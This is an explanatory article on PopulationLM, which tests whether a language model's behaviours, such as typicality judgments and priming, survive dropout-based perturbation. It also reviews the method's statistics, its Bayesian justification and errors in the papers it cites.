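# PopulationLM and the use of perturbed model variants to test whether a behaviour is stable

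## Why one checkpoint may mislead

PopulationLM is an open-source tool for checking whether a behaviour observed in a language model is stable. It makes slightly altered copies of one model and asks every copy the same questions, so a researcher can see how many copies show the behaviour and how strongly. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for research that looks for human-like habits of thought in language models. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in March 2024.

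Most research of this kind tests a single checkpoint, meaning one saved set of trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Suppose the checkpoint links "robin" to "bird" more strongly than it links "penguin" to "bird", much as people do. The researcher has learned how this checkpoint handles these particular questions, but not whether the preference would survive a small change in the model. The preference may depend on a large part of the network, or on a few units that happen to produce it.

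### What a language model outputs

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The probabilities add up to one. The model generates text, such as a chatbot's reply, by picking tokens one after another according to these probabilities.

Causal models, such as GPT-2 and Llama, predict the next word from the words before it. Masked models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, fill in a blank and can use the words on both sides. Given "The ___ sang at dawn", a masked model can use the singing to favour "robin", while a causal model that has reached the blank has only "The" to go on. For a sentence like "A robin is a ___" the two kinds can face nearly the same test, and the researcher reads off the probability of "bird" in each. The distinction matters later, because causal and masked models often behaved differently in the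 PopulationLM studies. (Roberts and colleagues list the first GPT as a masked model in one of their tables. It is a causal one.)

### Four things an evaluator can vary

An evaluator who distrusts a single result can vary the sampled output, the prompt, the model's internals or the training run.

Sampling is the easiest way to get varied answers from a model. Chat software usually draws each word at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, which a temperature setting flattens or sharpens before the draw. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) measure this variation in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*. Keeping the task, model, prompt and settings fixed, they send the same request N times, each in a new session with no earlier context, and group the answers that mean the same thing. If answer i occurs nᵢ times, its estimated probability is nᵢ/N.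 To compare two conditions p and q they use, among other measures, the total variation distance, ½ Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|, which is 0 when the answers occur in the same proportions and 1 when the two conditions have no answer in common.

The main example is a question of taste. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, was asked to name the best music album ever, 50 times at each of three temperatures. At the lowest temperature, 0.8, it named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of runs and *Abbey Road* in the rest. At 2.0, the split was 82% to 18%. When an earlier message had stated a dislike of *The Dark Side of the Moon*, that album fell from 90% to 0% at temperature 0.8, a distance of 0.90. A second example has a correct answer. Under rules in the prompt, a borrower with annual debt payments of 40% of income is medium risk, but the model sometimes returned "High". How often it did so depended strongly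 on which of five wordings the request used.

Increasing the runs from 50 to 300 raised the number of different albums under the stated dislike from 7 to 11 at temperature 2.0, though the new albums were rare. As Garcia-Lorite and Merino stress, these results concern one model under one set of conditions. Repeated sampling is most useful with commercial models, where outsiders see only text. With an open model, a researcher can read the probabilities directly, and sampling a one-word answer gives only a noisy estimate of them. Even ten thousand samples would not show how a slightly different model would answer.

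Changing the prompt tests whether a behaviour follows the meaning of a question or its wording. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes GPT models that appeared to value saving more lives in moral dilemmas. Many of the preferences reversed when Oh and Demberg relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

The best-known case of this kind is by now history. In 2023 Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5, then a leading OpenAI model, passed tests of theory of mind (the ability to track what other people believe) about as well as nine-year-old children. In one story Sam finds an opaque bag full of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate". Asked to complete "She believes that the bag is full of", the model gave "chocolate", the right answer, 99%. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind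 Tasks*, changed the story so that the right answer changed too:

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

The correct answer in all four is popcorn, or at least not chocolate. Ullman also corrected his first version, which had reported that the transparent bag flipped the model's answer to another question, about what Sam loves eating. He traced that flip to an accidental double space in his prompt.

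He concluded that one telling failure should outweigh many successes. A machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails on 213 × 261 has probably memorised answers, and a score above 99% would hide this. Part of his evidence is now out of date. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) took seven of his changes and wrote a new task based on the principle behind each, since the originals may have entered later training data. Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini solved most of the new tasks. Almost all of the models still failed when a moved object sat in a transparent container or on top of a container rather than inside it.

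A failure after a prompt change is hard to interpret because changing the prompt also changes the question. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-container story in small steps and concluded that models often failed because they did not make the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container also recognises what is in it. If so, the failures may have little to do with reasoning about beliefs.

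An evaluator can test whether a behaviour is stable by switching off some of the model's units or adding noise to its weights, then asking the same question again. A behaviour that disappears after slight damage depended on something narrow. PopulationLM does this by switching off random sets of units, so it needs a model whose weights are open. Roberts and colleagues cite Ullman as a motive for the method (they write that he tested GPT-4, but it was GPT-3.5), though his work is a loose fit for it. If a model has learned only the usual pattern of the popcorn story, all fifty damaged copies may pass the original version. The population will then look stable, and only a new story would expose the problem.

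The last option is to train the model again from a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. This shows whether a behaviour comes from the training recipe or from one particular run, which a general claim about a kind of model needs to establish. It also takes far more compute than the other options. Roberts and colleagues accept that groups of independently trained models generally give better estimates of uncertainty than their approximation, but they did not use such groups for this reason.

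### The statistical terms

Five terms recur in all these studies.

- Correlation: a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two quantities move together. If the probability of "bird" falls steadily as the animal in the prompt becomes a less typical bird, its correlation with typicality is close to 1.
- Effect size: how large a difference or relationship is. A rise in a word's probability from 0.20 to 0.60 is a large effect, and a rise from 0.20 to 0.21 is a small one.
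- p-value: the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Ten heads in ten tosses has a p-value of about 0.001 if the coin is fair.
- Power: the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. With a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a test that demands nine heads in ten tosses will catch the bias about one time in twenty.
- Paired test: a comparison of two measurements on the same subject. Each of fifty model copies scores a sentence with and without an introduction, and the test looks at the fifty differences.

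Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Roberts and colleagues make the common mistake of describing significance as a measure of the probability of the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. A p-value is calculated under that assumption, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean there is a 1% chance that the assumption is true.

A small p-value does not mean an effect is large. Lin gives the example of a statistically significant shift in moral ratings where all the model's answers fall within 0.3 points of each other on a seven-point scale. The answers vary so little that even a trivial shift is significant.

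Roberts and colleagues also hold that statistical power matters less than significance in this field, because a missed effect is unlikely to do harm. That is reasonable for researchers who want to avoid sensational claims, but less so for those who report that a behaviour is absent, as Roberts and colleagues do in one of their two experiments.

### What the 2023 review found

To show that the problem was general, Roberts and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of human-like behaviour in language models. Their table lists thirteen papers on seven kinds of behaviour, including theory of mind, logical reasoning, framing effects and a tendency to reuse recent sentence structures. Most of the papers counted how often an answer occurred or described the output in words, without a statistical test. Most did change one thing at a time in at least some of their experiments.

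Roberts and colleagues write in their review that less than a third of the papers reported significance levels, but their own table marks five of the thirteen, or 38%. They also write that no study used uncertainty estimation to perturb the model or the input systematically. Ullman had changed the input, but by hand and a few stories at a time. He acknowledged that he had no generator of variations, and defended this on the ground that later models would train on whatever such a generator produced.

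*Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2024), published by the same group a year later, has a longer table with a separate column for systematic perturbation. The table lists a 2022 study of sentence structure by Sinclair and colleagues, which the first review also covered, as having perturbed its data, so the claim about inputs was too strong. The claim about models holds up better, because the only study the table lists as perturbing a model is the group's own PopulationLM paper. The reviewers have their own tool to offer, but they say their review invalidates none of the findings it covers.

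### One subject and fifty copies

The argument for testing a population of models comes from psychology. A psychologist who tests one person cannot tell whether that person is typical or an outlier, and Roberts and colleagues hold that the same is true of a researcher who tests one checkpoint. They decided against pooling different models, such as BERT and GPT-2, as subjects in one experiment, because some behaviours appear only in particular models, for instance only above a certain size, and a mixed group would obscure them. Each population therefore consists of perturbed copies of a single base model, usually fifty.

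Fifty copies of one model share a single training run and differ only in which units are off, whereas people in a psychology experiment have separate histories. If an accident of training spread an odd behaviour widely through the network, every copy is likely to have it. Roberts and colleagues concede part of this, writing that nobody knows how closely such a population resembles a group of humans. They claim only that a group result will be more robust, because poorly supported behaviours tend to drop out.

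The importance of the objection depends on the question. Randomly damaged copies of BERT are the right sample for testing whether one of BERT's behaviours survives such damage. But when the question is whether masked models in general show the behaviour, BERT is one observation, however many copies it has. Counting the copies as separate evidence is then pseudoreplication, which means treating repeated measurements of one thing as independent. Lin describes the same error with sampled text, when a researcher analyses 1,000 outputs of one model as though they came from 1,000 participants.

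Survey statisticians use the design effect to measure how much information is lost when measurements within a group are correlated. It equals 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of measurements per group and ρ is the correlation between them. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies this formula to model evaluation. If there are fifty copies of each base model and ρ = 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 0.9 × 49, or about 45. Each set of fifty copies then carries about as much information about models in general as 1.1 independent models.

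Adding base models helps, but slowly. *GYROval* reports that the usual advice is to have around 50 independent groups, and that with panels of 11 to 20 models, a test designed for a 5% false-positive rate has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. The PopulationLM paper uses nine base models, several of them closely related. For studies with very few models, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends reporting the results as descriptions of the models tested and basing any wider claim on the sample of test questions.

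## How PopulationLM makes fifty variants from one model

PopulationLM makes its variants with dropout, a training technique from the early 2010s. At each training step, dropout sets a random fraction of a network's units (the numbers each layer passes to the next) to zero. Because the network cannot rely on any particular unit, it is less likely to memorise its training data. Dropout is normally turned off after training, so the finished model uses all its units.

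Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training, so the same question gets a slightly different answer on each run. The spread of the answers estimates the model's uncertainty. Roberts and colleagues had ruled out independently trained models because of their cost, and they chose Monte Carlo dropout over two other ways to estimate uncertainty. The first, running a single network once, is fast but less accurate. The second, varying the input, would work even with closed commercial models, but changing one token in a long prompt has little influence on the output. Dropout needs no new training and alters the model itself. Unlike the usual method, their version, stratified Monte Carlo dropout, saves the dropout masks and reuses them.

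### The procedure

1. Choose a dropout rate p, usually 0.1.
2. Draw a mask: for every unit, a 0 with probability p and a 1 otherwise. Units with a 0 are off.
3. Multiply the surviving units by 1/(1 − p), so that the next layer receives a signal of about the usual strength.
4. Store the mask. The base model with this mask is one variant. Repeat from step 2 until there are fifty.
5. Run every stimulus (each test sentence) through every variant and record the probability of the target word.
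6. Keep all the answers, without averaging them, and run the statistics on the full set.

Suppose a layer outputs 2, 1, 4 and 3, the dropout rate is 0.25, and the mask switches off the second unit. After rescaling, the next layer receives 2.67, 0, 5.33 and 4. The total rises from 10 to 12 because the second unit's output was small. Across many masks, the total averages 10. Roberts and colleagues do not mention the rescaling (step 3), but PyTorch, the software library they build on, does it by default.

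With 50 variants and about 570 test items, step 6 produces about 28,500 probabilities. The research group's later studies do not always follow this step. In the study of the fan effect (people recall items more slowly when the items share features), Roberts and colleagues used the median of the 50 variants' answers as the population's prediction.

### Why the masks need to be stored

In ordinary Monte Carlo dropout, the software draws a new mask for each run. This is good enough for measuring how much the answers to one question vary, but it is poor for comparing two questions, because the two answers come from models with different masks.

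Suppose the probability of a sentence has a standard deviation of 0.10 across variants, and an introductory sentence raises it by 0.02 on average. With stored masks, each variant scores the sentence both with and without the introduction. If the rise has a standard deviation of only about 0.02 across variants, the standard error of the average rise is 0.02/√50, or about 0.003, which puts the effect about seven standard errors from zero. With new masks for every run, the two scores come from different variants, so the variation between variants adds to both. The standard deviation of the difference is then about 0.14 and the standard error 0.02, so the same effect is one standard error from zero and the test would probably miss it.

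Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, made a new group of 30 variants for every survey question. They wanted to know how much the variants disagreed about each question, which does not require a paired test. But because each question gets different variants, part of the difference in disagreement between two questions is due to chance. A standard deviation estimated from 30 values is typically off by about 13%, even if the values follow a normal distribution.

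Storing a mask is only straightforward if the mask does not depend on the prompt. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.utils.ensemble_utils.dropout*, from a different library for estimating uncertainty in language models, contains two ways of drawing one. The first has one entry per unit, and every token in the text gets the same entries, so a unit that is off stays off for the whole sentence. The second has a separate entry for each unit at each token position. A unit can then be off for the third word and on for the fourth, and a mask drawn for a twelve-token sentence does not cover a fifteen-token one. (Both draw a new mask at every call, so a researcher who wanted lasting variants would have to add the storage.)

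The first way fits the idea of a variant as a slightly damaged model. Roberts and colleagues describe a mask of neurons placed on the network, which seems to match this, but they do not specify where in the network the masks go, and the location matters. GPT-2, for example, has dropout on its embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens), on the output of each attention and feed-forward block, and on the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. There is one attention weight for every pair of tokens, so a fixed mask can cover these weights for prompts of different lengths only if the software makes it for the longest prompt and trims it for shorter ones.

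Masks on units take very little space. Llama-2 7B, for example, has 32 layers and passes 4,096 numbers between them. Masks on the embeddings and on the two block outputs in every layer need 65 × 4,096 entries, or 266,240 bits, which is about 33 kilobytes per variant and 1.7 megabytes for fifty. Adding the 11,008 inner units of each feed-forward block brings the total to about 77 kilobytes per variant. PyTorch stores each yes-or-no value in a whole byte, so the masks take eight times as much space in practice, or about 31 megabytes for all fifty variants.

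The estimate of 14 gigabytes for a frozen mask on a model of this size corresponds to a two-byte entry for each of the 7 billion weights. At one bit per weight, the mask would take up 875 megabytes. PopulationLM does not need such a mask because it switches off units rather than individual weights. A researcher may not need to store a mask at all. *Low-Memory Dropout*, a tutorial for the graphics-processor programming language Triton, replaces the mask with a single 32-bit seed from which the program regenerates it. Fifty seeds take up 200 bytes. The main constraint is computing time, since every test sentence needs fifty runs.

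### The Bayesian reading and its critics

Roberts and colleagues justify dropout populations with a theorem from *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016), which showed that dropout training can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. Instead of a single set of weights, a Bayesian modeller keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights, called the posterior, and updates it as data arrive. The exact calculation is infeasible for a large network.

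Let Mᵢ be the trained weights feeding layer i and zᵢ a list of random zeros and ones. Dropout replaces Mᵢ with Wᵢ = Mᵢ · diag(zᵢ), which removes the weights of every unit whose entry in zᵢ is zero, so a trained network and a dropout rate define a distribution over weights. Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) approximately minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between this distribution and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly normal, and a deep one feeds the output of one such process into another. To make a prediction, one runs the network T times with different random zᵢ and averages the results. The uncertainty is the variance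 of the T results plus a constant for noise in the data.

The theorem requires that the network was trained with dropout, in principle before every layer of weights, and that the strength of the weight decay matches the assumed prior (what the modeller believed before seeing data). Transformers, the type of network behind all the models here, do not usually have dropout before every weight matrix. The proof does not apply at all to models trained without any dropout.

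Osband (2016), in *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, objected that the spread of dropout predictions need not shrink as data grow, though a Bayesian's uncertainty should. A small case shows why. Suppose a network has to learn one number, whose average in the data is ȳ, by adding up K units with equal shares of a total W. With rescaling, the expected squared error of the masked network, apart from a constant for noise in the data, is

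(ȳ − W)² + W² · p / ((1 − p)K).

The first term is the error of the average prediction, and the second is the variance that the masks cause. The minimum is at W = ȳ / (1 + p/((1 − p)K)), where the standard deviation across masks is W · √(p/((1 − p)K)). If ȳ = 10 and the rate is 0.1, a single unit gives a standard deviation of 3, because nine variants in ten predict 10 and the rest predict 0. A hundred units give 0.33. Neither formula includes the number of observations, so these values are the same after a hundred observations as after a million. An ordinary estimate of an average, by contrast, becomes ten times more precise with every hundredfold increase in data.

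*Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) lets the network learn its own dropout rate during training. The learned rate fell as the data increased, so the spread shrank too. This defends the Bayesian interpretation for networks whose rate is fitted to the data, but it doesn't cover the fixed rate of 0.1 that PopulationLM recommends. The spread of a PopulationLM population depends heavily on the rate the researcher picked, and it does not measure how much evidence the model has seen about robins. Comparing the spread for robins with the spread for penguins at the same rate can still be informative, but the theorem does not guarantee what the comparison measures.

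*Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) gives another interpretation of dropout training, as a search for the single most probable set of weights for a whole family of models at once. The family includes the network with all its units on and a model that averages the predictions of many masked networks. The network with all units on did best on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, while the averaged predictions did best on language modelling, apparently because averaging smooths the probabilities. In language modelling, the gap on the training data was wider for rare words.

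The base model is not the average of its variants, so comparing it with its population can show a systematic difference even when no behaviour has been lost. Counterfactual prompting removes some of this difference because it changes one item in a prompt while measuring the probability of the same word.

### Which behaviours survive

Roberts and colleagues cite Gal and Ghahramani's Gaussian process result to support their claim that poorly supported behaviours tend to disappear. The theorem does not establish this. It concerns the distance between two distributions over weights, and an approximate posterior can contain odd behaviours that the data supported or that the approximation introduced.

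Roberts, Moore and Fisher (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?*, give the more intuitive argument that damage is more likely to remove a behaviour that depends on a few neurons than one spread widely across the network. They also call a preference poorly supported if it proves brittle under perturbation. Under that definition, the claim that perturbation tends to remove poorly supported behaviours is true by definition and cannot be tested, but the version about the number of neurons can be tested with arithmetic.

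A route here means a group of units that supports a behaviour only if all of them are on. A behaviour with several separate routes survives as long as one of them is intact.

| How the network produces the behaviour | Variants that keep it at rate 0.1 | At rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 90% | 50% |
| Ten units, all needed | 35% | 0.1% |
| Three separate routes of ten units | 72% | 0.3% |
| Ten separate routes of ten units | 99% | 1% |

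Each unit stays on with probability 0.9, so a behaviour that depends on one unit survives in 90% of variants. A behaviour that needs ten units together survives in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If any one of three separate ten-unit routes can produce the behaviour, all three fail in 0.65³, or 28%, of variants, so the behaviour survives in 72%. It involves thirty units but is still lost more often than the behaviour that depends on one. In this model, redundancy protects a behaviour, and the number of units alone is a poor guide to how often it survives.

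Real networks are rarely so all-or-nothing. The authors' intuition that spreading a behaviour over more units makes it more stable is more accurate when the units' contributions add up, because losses average out. Suppose units contribute equally to a signal, and the behaviour appears whenever the rescaled signal reaches at least 80% of its normal strength. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the behaviour appears in 90% of variants if there is one unit, 93% if there are ten, and practically all if there are a hundred.

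So whether a behaviour survives depends on how the network computes it, which the researcher usually does not know. A model may be good at a long chain of reasoning in which every step matters, yet most of its variants may lose the ability. Survival shows only that a behaviour is robust to this sort of damage, not that it is genuine or human-like, since training can also spread an accidental behaviour widely through the network.

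### Why a rate of 0.1

Two earlier papers on transformers, by Shelmanov and colleagues (2021) and Vazhentsev and colleagues (2022), found that a dropout rate of 0.1 was the most effective for discouraging wrong and poorly supported answers. Roberts and colleagues then tried rates from 0.1 to 0.8. Higher rates brought no advantage, and above 0.5 all the correlations they were studying disappeared, so they recommend 0.1.

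The table above may explain why few behaviours survive at high rates. At a rate of 0.5, a route of ten units stays intact in about one variant in a thousand, so a behaviour would need hundreds of separate routes to have a good chance of surviving. The variants have probably also lost much of their general language ability at such rates, so we can learn very little from the disappearance of one behaviour.

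The sweep did not test dropout rates below 0.1. BERT and GPT-2 were trained with dropout at 0.1, so they probably tolerate it, but in a model trained without dropout, a rate of 0.02 or 0.05 might better separate fragile behaviours from sturdy ones. Reporting several rates could also help, because a single test at 0.1 would not distinguish a behaviour that disappears at 0.15 from one that lasts until 0.4.

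### Whether fifty variants are enough

Roberts and colleagues call fifty variants an acceptable compromise between limiting computation and getting a population that differs significantly from its base model. They measured this difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of numbers using a curve for each set that shows the share of its numbers below any given value. The result is the largest vertical gap between the two curves, which is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap.

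Two experiments apply PopulationLM to nine models. The typicality experiment tests whether a model's probabilities follow how typical an item is of its category, and the priming experiment tests whether a sentence becomes more probable after another with a similar structure.

| Model | Typicality: gap (p-value) | Priming: gap (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.056 (≈ 0.055) | 0.04 (< 0.05) |
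| BERT Base | 0.051 (≈ 0.108) | 0.03 (≈ 0.06) |
| BERT Large | 0.072 (< 0.01) | 0.05 (< 0.01) |
| GPT | 0.069 (< 0.01) | 0.08 (< 0.01) |
| DistilGPT-2 | −0.072 (< 0.01) | 0.45 (< 0.01) |
| GPT-2 | −0.03 (≈ 0.685) | 0.29 (≈ 0.1) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.075 (< 0.01) | 0.51 (< 0.01) |
| RoBERTa Base | 0.065 (< 0.02) | 0.08 (< 0.01) |
| RoBERTa Large | 0.15 (< 0.1) | 0.19 (< 0.1) |

Roberts and colleagues conclude that the populations differ from their base models, except for GPT-2, BERT Base and, in the typicality experiment only, DistilBERT. Most of the typicality gaps are small, however, and for BERT Large the two curves are never more than 7 percentage points apart. In the GPT-2 family, the gaps are far larger for priming than for typicality, which they take as a sign that the comparison holds only for the task tested.

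Two of the values are negative, although a largest gap cannot be. The minus signs may record which of the two curves is higher, as some software also reports this, but the authors do not explain them.

The p-value for GPT-2 on priming is also hard to accept. At equal sample sizes, a larger gap always has a smaller p-value, yet GPT-2 has a gap of 0.29 with p ≈ 0.1 while BERT Base has a gap of 0.03 with p ≈ 0.06. With 1,500 sentences, the p-value for a gap of 0.29 would be practically zero, so GPT-2's population probably did differ from the base model on priming. The "< 0.1" for RoBERTa Large, which has the largest typicality gap, may be a misprint for 0.01.

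The typicality p-values also show why the test cannot determine the size of the population. They depend on the gap and on an effective sample size, nm/(n + m), where n and m are the sizes of the two samples. The three exact p-values in the typicality column each imply an effective size of roughly 560, which is close to the number of items in the experiment (ten categories of just under sixty items). The formula gives this result when one sample is the base model's answers and the other is much larger, so the larger sample is probably the pooled answers of all fifty variants.

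In that case the number of variants hardly matters to the test. With fifty variants the effective size is 98% of the number of items, and with five it is 83%. BERT Large's gap of 0.072 would still have a p-value of about 0.014 with five variants. The test is a sensible way to check whether dropout changed the model's answers, but a significant result does not show that fifty variants are enough to describe the change.

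Roberts and colleagues also defend the choice of fifty variants by noting that, within each family, the models with larger gaps in one experiment also had larger gaps in the other. They take this as a hint that fifty may be enough for the deep Gaussian process to emerge. Ignoring minus signs, the order does match in the BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa families, which would happen by chance about once in 72 times. But a consistent order suggests that some models are more sensitive to dropout than others, which could show up with twenty variants or two hundred. Any link to a Gaussian process comes from how the model was trained, and drawing more variants only gives a better estimate of the distribution that training produced.

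It is better to choose the number of variants based on how precise the answer has to be. If 90% of all possible variants show a behaviour, the share in a sample of fifty will typically be between 86% and 94%. An average over fifty variants has a standard error of about one seventh of their standard deviation, which is precise enough for many purposes. Fifty variants are too few to detect rare failures reliably. If a behaviour breaks down in 2% of variants, there is a 36% chance that a sample of fifty includes none of them.

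### Models trained without dropout

The models in the 2023 paper are mostly of a generation that used dropout in training, but many later models do not use it. Large models now often see each training text only about once, which leaves little memorisation for dropout to prevent. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared masked and causal models trained with different amounts of dropout on a single pass through the data, and the models without it did better on later tests. For models with fewer than 100 million parameters, however, Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024) found in *STLM Engineering Report* that dropout still helps against overfitting on small datasets and may even improve the fit when there is plenty of data.

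Google used no dropout in the initial training of PaLM, one of its large language models, according to its 2022 report. Meta's original code for Llama has no dropout layers. The widely used Hugging Face versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma have a dropout setting only for the attention weights, and it is zero by default. A default does not prove how a company trained its model, but it is consistent with the general practice.

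Software that only switched existing dropout layers back on would leave a model that has none unchanged. Roberts and colleagues write that PopulationLM works with any PyTorch-compatible network, but they do not explain what it does with a network that has no dropout layers. It evidently altered such networks, since they later reported populations of Llama-2 and Gemma that behaved differently from the base models. A researcher who wants to repeat those results needs to know where the dropout masks were added.

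In a model trained with dropout at 0.1, each variant resembles the masked networks that training optimised, so the variants are in some sense all competent versions of the model. If a model was trained without dropout, switching off a tenth of its units takes it outside the conditions of its training. The variants are then only damaged copies, and the Bayesian reading doesn't apply to them. This complicates comparisons between models. In the fan-effect study, Roberts and colleagues tested RoBERTa and GPT-2 alongside Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and SOLAR. If a behaviour survived better in RoBERTa and GPT-2, the reason could be that they were trained with dropout.

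There is some evidence that models trained without dropout can tolerate it at inference. *Protein Language Model Zero-Shot Fitness Predictions are Improved by Inference-only Dropout* (2025) studies models that learn from protein sequences as language models learn from text, and can predict how well a mutated protein will work. The method adds one dropout layer between the embeddings and the rest of the network, runs the model many times and averages the predictions. The averages were more accurate than the original predictions on part of a standard benchmark, even for models trained without dropout. A dropout rate of 0.1 worked well across the models.

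That result makes it harder to argue that dropout merely damages such models. But it concerns averages, and an average can improve while the individual variants get worse. It also concerns a single dropout layer near the input, whereas a mask on every layer of a large language model does much more damage. Researchers can avoid dropout by adding noise to the weights or to the offsets in the normalisation layers, but they still have to choose how much noise to add.

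However the variants are made, it helps to compare how well they and the base model predict ordinary text. If the variants are much worse, a behaviour may have disappeared because the perturbation damaged the model as a whole. If they are nearly as good, its disappearance more likely reflects something about the behaviour itself.

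## Typical birds and tools: a behaviour that survived with a weaker correlation

The first behaviour Roberts and colleagues tested on a population was typicality, people's tendency to see some members of a category as better examples than others. Most people find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and a chair more typical furniture than a vase. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch measured this in 1975 by asking 209 native English speakers to rate how good an example each item was of its category, from 1 (most typical) to 7 (least typical). Her list has 565 items in ten categories of 50 to 60 items each: furniture, tools, toys, weapons, sports, vegetables, clothing, birds, fruit and vehicles.

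Typicality affects how people think as well as how they fill in rating scales. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than that a penguin is one. They also learn a category faster from typical examples, and are more willing to believe something about all birds after hearing it about robins than about penguins.

### The original test on single models

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, turned Rosch's list into 565 sentences of the form "A robin is a bird". For each sentence, they recorded the log probability that a model assigned to the last word, such as "bird" after "A robin is a". If the model follows human typicality, this number should be higher for robins than for penguins.

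This is counterfactual prompting, since only the item changes. Measuring the probability of "robin" instead would have caused two problems. Common words get high probabilities in almost any sentence, and some models split rare words into pieces. RoBERTa, for example, breaks "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich", and the first piece makes the second almost certain, which inflates the score of the whole sentence.

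Misra and colleagues used the Spearman correlation to compare the models with people. This measure depends only on the order of two lists and is 1 when the orders match. The models, which included GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, had correlations between 0.24 and 0.41. Larger models generally did better, except in the ALBERT family. All of the models separated typical from atypical items less sharply than people do.

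They also tested a simpler model, which predicts each word from the four words before it using counts from English Wikipedia. It had the lowest correlation, but several of the smaller neural networks had correlations only slightly higher. Some of the effect therefore probably comes from remembered word sequences. A population test does not remove this part, because a network can store a common phrase redundantly enough for it to survive dropout.

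### Fifty variants of nine models

Roberts and colleagues repeated the test on nine models from the BERT, GPT and RoBERTa families, with fifty variants of each. They cleared the input after every prompt so one question could not influence the next.

They also changed the measure. Their main analysis calculates the Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits the data, from the probability itself instead of its logarithm. This makes the result sensitive to a few extreme values. If a model gives "bird" a probability of about 0.01 after most birds and 0.5 after two of them, those two birds largely determine the Pearson correlation. A Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so the two birds count as first and second, however large the gap between them and the rest.

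The typicality effect persisted in nearly every category. The exceptions were tools in the DistilBERT, DistilGPT-2 and RoBERTa Base populations, and vegetables in the DistilBERT population. However, the total correlation across all ten categories was lower in the populations than in the base models, and Roberts and colleagues concluded that the base models overestimate the true correlation.

The effect was stronger in categories whose items appear often in BERT's training data. In these categories, typicality explained between 10% and 25% of the variance in the probabilities for every population except that of the first GPT, which was trained on much less text. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.32 to 0.5, since the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation. The paper also gives the maximum as about 20% instead of 25%, and it sets the threshold for a well-represented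 category at an average of 60,000 occurrences per item in one place and 80,000 in another.

Roberts and colleagues take the stronger correlation in common categories as a sign that the models understand these categories better. Some of the increase may simply come from leaving out the other categories. The word "bird" may be a likelier completion than "furniture" in any sentence, so a total over ten categories mixes differences between category words with differences in typicality, and using fewer categories reduces this mixing. They acknowledge that only the comparisons within a category are properly controlled, and they report the total mainly to compare it with the original study.

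Masked models had much higher total correlations than causal ones, and the form of the question may explain part of the difference. A masked model that can see the full stop after the blank in "A robin is a ___." can infer that the missing word is a noun, while a causal model might continue with "small" or "common". The causal model then gives the category word a low probability even when it has learned the right association.

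*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence for a difference between the two kinds of model. It studied more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters, without using dropout. It compared each model's embedding of an item with its embedding of the category name to check whether typical items were closer to the category. The correlation with human ratings was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most causal models, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. All the models grouped items into the right categories well above chance, so the causal models' weakness mainly concerns degrees of typicality within a category. BERT Large still matched or beat models a hundred times its size at grouping.

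Causal models do better on some other measures. In a second experiment, Misra and colleagues gave models an invented fact such as "Robins can dax" and measured the probability of "All birds can dax". The causal models followed typicality slightly better than masked models of similar size. Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate items from 1 to 10. Its average ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with American data on how readily people name each item when they list members of a category. The prompt explained typicality and used the robin and the penguin as its example, so this result concerns the model's ability to apply a concept on request and gives little evidence about whether typicality influences the words it predicts in ordinary text.

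### Categories that fade first

In their sweep of dropout rates, Roberts and colleagues also looked at when each category lost its typicality effect. Categories that are common in the training data tended to keep the effect at higher rates than rarer ones did. They suggest that the persistence of the effect under dropout is another measure of how well a model understands a category.

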